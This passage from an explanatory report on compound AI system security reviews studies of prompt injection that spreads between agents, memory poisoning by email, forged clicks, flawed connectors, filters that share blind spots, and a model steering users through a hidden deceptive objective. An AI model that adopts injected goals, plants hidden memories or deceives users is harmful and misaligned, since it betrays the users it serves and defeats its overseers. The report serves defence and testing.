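A sound proof engine protects AlphaGeometry because every proof has to pass through it before reaching the user. Most compound systems have no such checkpoint. The retriever's documents become the model's evidence, the model's summary becomes a memory, and the memory becomes part of later instructions. If one of these is corrupt, the result can be bad even if every later component works correctly.

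### From an email to a trusted memory

Text can gain authority as it moves through a system. *AgentWorm* (2026) describes an attack in which one agent persuades another to copy text into AGENTS.md, a file of standing instructions. At the start of every session, the agent's software loads that file into the system prompt, which the model treats as authoritative. The copied text also directs the agent to pass on the whole attack whenever it replies in a shared channel.

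A single email can corrupt an agent's memory. In *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (July 2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues trained a model to write emails that plant false memories in personal agents. A real attacker wouldn't see how the victim's agent reacted, so they trained the model against a local imitation of one. An attack succeeded only if the agent stored the false memory, didn't reveal it in its reply, and acted differently in a later session because of it. Attacks succeeded in 49 of 56 test cases on OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, when it ran GPT-5.4, and in 40 of 56 on an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers assumed that users don't read their agent's memory files or watch its tool calls, which is probably true of most users.

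A filter on incoming email can stop this attack only when the email arrives. In the later session, which may be weeks afterward, the agent reads only its own notes.

### Spread from one assistant to another

Two experiments from 2026 measured how far corruption spreads between agents. They led to different conclusions about how serious the problem is, largely because the attackers had different tools.

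*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) simulated 36 workflows in which 3 to 12 people each had an assistant with its own private memory. The assistants could not message each other, but they read, wrote and edited documents for their users, and some of those documents were passed to other users' assistants. The attacker planted one poisoned document containing a goal and an instruction to send every future document through the attacker's outside web service before saving it. The goals ranged from a preference for Coca-Cola to repeatedly running the attacker's software. The service returned each document with a fresh copy of the attack inside.

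The first hop is an assistant infected directly by the planted document. If that assistant writes a document that infects another assistant, that is the second hop. The last column of the table gives the estimated chance that a chain continues from one hop to the next, corrected for simulations that ended while the attack was still spreading.

| Model | Assistants that stored the goal | Runs reaching hop 2 | Runs reaching hop 4 | Adopted the goal on reading an infected document | Chance of continuing per hop |
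|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 57% | 24% | 69% | 71% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 47% | 67% | 44% | 76% | 84% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 92% | 61% | 94% | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 93% | 76% | 100% | 98% |

If 71% of chains survive each hop, the share still surviving halves about every two hops, since 0.71² ≈ 0.5. At 98%, halving would take more than 30 hops.

Assistants usually adopted the goal once they read an infected document, so the spread was limited by how rarely they read one. Only 18–55% of the documents that clean assistants read carried the attack, depending on the model. Infected assistants often failed to copy the attack into what they wrote, especially with GPT-5.6 Luna and Kimi-K2.6.

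In larger simulations, with 30 assistants and three planted documents, the attack reached 60–80% of assistants running GPT-5.6 Luna and at least 90% of those running GPT-OSS-120B or DeepSeek-V4-Pro. More than half of the infected assistants infected nobody, while the fifth that spread it most caused 69% of transmissions. In one run, a document was still infecting new readers 41 time steps after an assistant wrote it. Wiping an infected assistant's memory would not have ended that outbreak, because the same document could have reinfected it.

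These rates depend on conditions that favored the attacker. Every assistant in a simulation ran the same model, and the researchers had tuned the attack to that model. Tuning took 4,002 trial runs for GPT-5.6 Luna. They stopped similar tuning against Grok 4.6 after 571 runs because of the cost. At that point, about a fifth of attacks were reaching the second hop. OpenClaw, which ran all the assistants, lets them contact any public website by default. A list of permitted sites would have cut off the attacker's service. Without it, the assistants have to reproduce the attack from memory, and the attack degrades with every hop.

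Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, studied how beliefs spread between agents by persuasion alone. They put six agents on a shared coding project and gave one a system prompt promoting a belief, which they had refined over many generations to make it spread. That agent could only send messages. A belief in AI supremacy took hold in teams running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B or Gemini 3 Flash, but not in teams running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Harmless beliefs, such as a devotion to whales, generally spread better. When the first agent could reach only one colleague, the belief seldom spread beyond that colleague.

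The researchers also passed beliefs along chains of up to ten hops. They wiped each agent's conversation after every meeting, so only its files remained. Many beliefs kept spreading but changed along the way. One belief about American technological dominance became a concern for the stability of Linux servers. An attacker who wants a particular action at the tenth hop therefore needs the message to stay intact as it spreads, a problem that the web service in *Share-Borne AI Virus* solved.

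Papadopoulos and colleagues judge the risk real but currently limited, partly because a short warning in an agent's system prompt made the agent almost immune. This is encouraging, since such a warning is very easy to add. But adaptive attackers have beaten other defences that only change the prompt, so an attack designed around the warning may still succeed.

### Many exposures, many routes

Small risks add up when an agent meets them often. With a 1% success rate, the first section's formula for repeated attempts gives, for 200 independent exposures,

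1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%.

The same calculation applies to shared documents. If 18% of documents carry an attack and 69% of readers adopt it, one read infects an assistant with probability 0.18 × 0.69 ≈ 12%. After ten reads, the chance of infection is about 73%.

Independence is a strong assumption. For Claude Opus 4.5 on Gray Swan's benchmark, the formula's estimate was nearly right for ten attempts but far too high for a hundred.

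Suppose the 1% average means that an attack always works on one agent setup in a hundred and never on the others. If an attacker sends it 200 times to one randomly chosen agent, the chance of success is still 1%. But if the attacker sends it once to each of 200 randomly chosen agents with different setups, the chance of hijacking at least one is 87% again. Dependence between attempts therefore protects a single user much better than it protects a company with hundreds of different agents.

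An attack's chance of success also depends on how the components connect. EchoLeak had to get past a series of safeguards. An attacker who must bypass five safeguards in a row, with an 80% chance at each, succeeds only 33% of the time. An attacker who can instead try five separate routes, each with a 5% chance of working, succeeds about 23% of the time. Adding a component can therefore make an attack harder or easier, since an extra filter adds a step to the attacker's chain while an extra tool usually adds a route.

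### Filters that fail together

Suppose a developer puts three filters in a row, and each misses 10% of attacks. If their errors are independent, 0.1³ = 0.1% of attacks get past all three. But the combined miss rate stays at 10% if they all miss the same attacks, so the second and third filters add no protection.

Even partial overlap removes most of the benefit. Say that 5% of attacks fool every filter, perhaps because they look like ordinary company policy, and that the filters err independently on the rest. For each filter to miss 10% overall, it must miss about 5.3% of the remaining attacks. The combined miss rate is then

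0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 5.0%,

which is fifty times the figure for independent filters. Separate tests would give the same 90% detection rate for each filter in all three cases. The developer has to run all the filters on the same attacks and count how many get past every one.

How often checks make the same errors depends on what they share. Tao and Yin's second runs failed along with the first when all the evidence was false, and Rando and Tramèr's trigger word corrupted both sizes of reward model. Attacks transferred less well between checks with separate origins, as with the Go adversary and the edits aimed at model judges.

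In these last two results, the attackers prepared for one target and then attacked another. An attacker who can test against the whole stack will look for a text that passes every filter. The adaptive attacks that broke several injection classifiers don't show how hard that is, because the researchers attacked each classifier separately. A developer who hasn't measured joint failures should plan for a joint failure rate much closer to 10% than to 0.1%.

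### Assume-guarantee reasoning

Computer scientists have a method for working out what a system guarantees from what its parts guarantee. In assume-guarantee reasoning, each component comes with a conditional promise. Write

⟨A⟩ M ⟨G⟩

for "component M guarantees G whenever its inputs satisfy A". If another component N supplies A under all conditions, and M turns A into G, then the two together guarantee G. A proof about the whole system has to do this for every condition. If no component supplies one of them, it stays in the final result as an assumption about the world.

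The certificates for retrieval already have this form. RobustRAG guarantees a correct answer to certain questions if at most one of ten passages is malicious, but nothing in RobustRAG limits how many pages a seller can publish. That limit has to come from another part of the system, such as a rule about who may write to the knowledge base.

Memory makes the argument circular, because an agent writes sound memories if the memories it reads are sound, and it wrote those memories itself in earlier sessions. The argument can still be valid as an induction over time. This requires that the memory starts sound and that no single step corrupts it. One successful email of the kind that Zhang, Zhao and colleagues generated breaks the second condition, and the proof then no longer covers any later session.

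The next table applies the method to the printer agent.

| Part | Promise | Condition | Support for the promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment card | Charges never exceed $200 | The agent cannot raise the limit | Proof, from the permissions |
| Fixed plan | Page text cannot add a tool call | The request and the tool descriptions are honest | Proof, from the data flow |
| Tool file | The code that runs is the code somebody reviewed | The reviewer's copy was the right one | Proof, from the file's hash |
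| Language model | It copies prices and features correctly | No page contains an attack that works on this model | Measurement |
| Judge | It ranks A above B | Its error on each printer is below $30 | Measurement |
| Product pages | C has the features listed | The seller is honest | Assumption |
| Purchasing service | It orders what the agent chose | The operator is honest | Assumption, until the card statement arrives |

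Which rows matter depends on what the developer wants to prove. The claim that the user loses at most $200 depends only on the first row, so it holds even if everything below that row fails. The claim that the agent buys printer A depends on nearly all the rows, including the honesty of strangers. This is why developers who limit an agent's permissions can prove limits on the damage it does, but not that it will do the task well.

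If the developer has measured how often each link fails, those rates can still give an upper bound on how often the whole chain fails. The chance that at least one link fails is at most the sum of the separate chances, even if the failures are correlated. If a relevant page is false 2% of the time, the model misreads a page 1% of the time, the judge misranks the printers 3% of the time and the purchasing service errs 0.5% of the time, the agent buys the wrong printer at most 6.5% of the time. This works when the failures are accidental. If the seller of printer C is an attacker, the seller decides whether the page is false, so the 2% no longer applies, and the developer would need rates that hold for the worst page the seller could write.

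The model deserves its own row in such an analysis, even when the developer runs it on private hardware. *The Mole in the Model* (Kaplan, 2026) criticises companies that download open-weight models, run them locally and conclude that they are safe. Running a model locally keeps prompts away from an outside provider, but the model still controls the agent's tools. A hash can prove that the weights are the ones the publisher released, but it cannot prove how they behave, which developers can only measure.

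### Conditions that nobody supplied

Several attacks on deployed agents in July 2026 exploited a condition that one component relied on but no other component guaranteed. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, treats four findings from about ten days that month as a single pattern.

Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, waits for the user to click before it starts any of nine built-in tasks, some of which read the user's email, documents or calendar. The security company Manifold Security found that the assistant never checks whether a person made the click. Another browser extension can forge one with six lines of code. The assistant relies on every click coming from the user, but the web page can't guarantee that because other extensions can alter it.

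Two limits reduced the damage. The Hacker News (2026) reports that in May, after an earlier flaw, Anthropic had restricted outside callers to a fixed set of tasks, so attackers could no longer supply their own prompts. In the default mode, the user also had to approve the forged task, but users who had switched on "Act without asking" lost that protection. There was no patch as of 14 July.

Zenity's *One Click, One Attacker-Controlled Agentic Insider* (2026) describes a flaw in ChatGPT's Workspace Agents, which OpenAI has since fixed. An employee who opened one link could unknowingly create an agent that had the employee's access, followed the attacker's instructions and did not ask for approval. The system in effect treated opening the link as consent to build and authorise an agent, and training a model to resist injected instructions would not have corrected that.

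A condition that holds when a proof is written can also fail later. PromptArmor's *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes* tracked 2,517 connectors, which link the two assistants to outside services, from mid-May to the end of June. In that time, 931 (37%) changed in some way. Of the connectors tracked, 283 started adding their own instructions to the model's context, and 21 that could previously only read data gained tools to create, edit or delete it. PromptArmor sells monitoring for such changes, and many of them were surely routine improvements. But a security argument that depended on one of those 21 connectors being read-only became false, usually without notice to the people relying on it.

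### What official guidance asks for

Guidance from public bodies covers both components and whole systems, but gives little help in working out what assurance about components implies for the whole system. NIST's 2025 taxonomy catalogues attacks and mitigations but does not provide a test that a system can pass. Its voluntary 2023 AI Risk Management Framework is closer to a whole-system approach. It recommends that organisations assess an AI system in the setting where they will use it, including risks from other companies' software and data, and warns that risks measured in a laboratory may differ from those in operation.

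In 2023, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, its American counterpart and other agencies published guidelines advising developers to model the threats to their system, track its supply chain, test its security before release and monitor it afterwards. On prompt injection, David C's later article for the Centre emphasises limits outside the model. In assume-guarantee terms, this advice amounts to proving the important properties without relying on any guarantee about the model's behaviour.

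OWASP organises its 2025 list for language-model applications by type of weakness, such as poisoned data, an insecure supply chain or excessive permissions. Its separate list for agents, from December 2025, adds poisoned memory, insecure communication between agents and failures that cascade from one agent to the next. These cover the kinds of spread described above. But a team with three filters could work through every entry on both lists and still not know whether the filters miss the same attacks.

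A safety case comes closest to making the missing step explicit. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Industries such as nuclear power have long relied on safety cases, and some AI developers have adopted the idea. A safety case can include proofs, measurements and assumptions, as long as the writer states which is which. But a model's developer can write one only for the model and the safeguards around it. A customer who adds a retriever, a memory and thirty connectors has to check that the developer's conditions still hold, and often nobody has written them down in a form that a customer could check.

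### Testing the parts or testing the whole

An experiment in *Same Dangerous Objective, Opposite Advice* (Li, 2026) is a good argument for testing the assembled system. Li gave GPT-5.6 Sol a hidden objective to steer a user towards one of two products, by deception if necessary. In one condition, the model that answered the user saw this objective. In the other, one call to the model turned the objective into a motivation, a second rewrote the motivation to remove dishonest tactics, and a third answered the user without seeing the original objective. Each condition produced 250 replies, on 25 fictional choices.

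| Reply | Saw the objective directly | Received the rewritten version |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended the hidden target | 14.8% | 26.0% |
| Recommended the other product | 30.4% | 6.4% |
| Made no choice | 54.8% | 67.6% |

A developer who tested the model by showing it the dangerous objective would have found that it leaned against the target by about 16 percentage points, but the assembled system leaned towards the target by about 20 points. The rewriting step also seemed to work when judged alone. In one recorded case, it removed a plan to play down the target's drawbacks but kept the aim of recommending that product.

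The effect is modest, since most replies in both conditions recommended neither product. Li tested only one model. The two conditions also differed in their prompts and number of calls, so the rewriting may not be the sole cause. Still, the experiment shows that a safe response in isolation need not carry over to a pipeline.

Assume-guarantee reasoning could have found this problem in advance, but only if the designer had written down that the answering model needs instructions free of any hidden preference. The rewriting step was guaranteed to use honest methods, which is a different condition. People tend not to write down conditions that seem obvious, such as that a click comes from a person. End-to-end testing can expose these conditions even if nobody thought of them. Banerjee and colleagues add that the code in a compound system is too large, and changes too often, for anyone to verify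 all of it, so a complete proof can't replace testing.

End-to-end tests are limited by the number of trials and the choice of attacks. If 300 independent attacks all fail, a developer can conclude with 95% confidence that the success rate is below 1%, because 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%. Showing that it is below 0.01% with the same confidence takes about 30,000 consecutive failed attacks. Both conclusions apply only to attacks like those tested, and an adaptive attacker will use others.

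The results also go out of date quickly. Suppose an agent uses ten connectors, and each has a 37% chance of changing within six weeks, as in PromptArmor's data. If the changes are independent, the chance that all ten are still as tested after six weeks is 0.63¹⁰, or about 1%. But a guarantee about one component survives changes elsewhere, as long as its own conditions still hold. For example, the $200 limit on the printer agent's card doesn't need retesting when the developer switches to another model.

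Tests of single components are also better at locating a problem. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, the total number of infected assistants showed that GPT-5.6 Luna was less vulnerable than DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but only the separate rates for reading and writing showed at which step the chain of infection broke. The paper suggests that screening widely shared documents would help a lot, since they caused much of the spread.

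For most developers, it makes sense to start with hard limits on the worst losses, because those limits rely on the fewest conditions. They can then attack the assembled system and treat each successful attack as evidence that a required condition was missing. If testers find a forged click, developers can add a check on where clicks come from and test that check separately after every update. They need to repeat the full attack whenever a part that other guarantees rely on changes. They can trigger it automatically when the model or a tool description changes, but not whenever a product page does, because sellers edit their pages all day and the agent has to read whatever is there.
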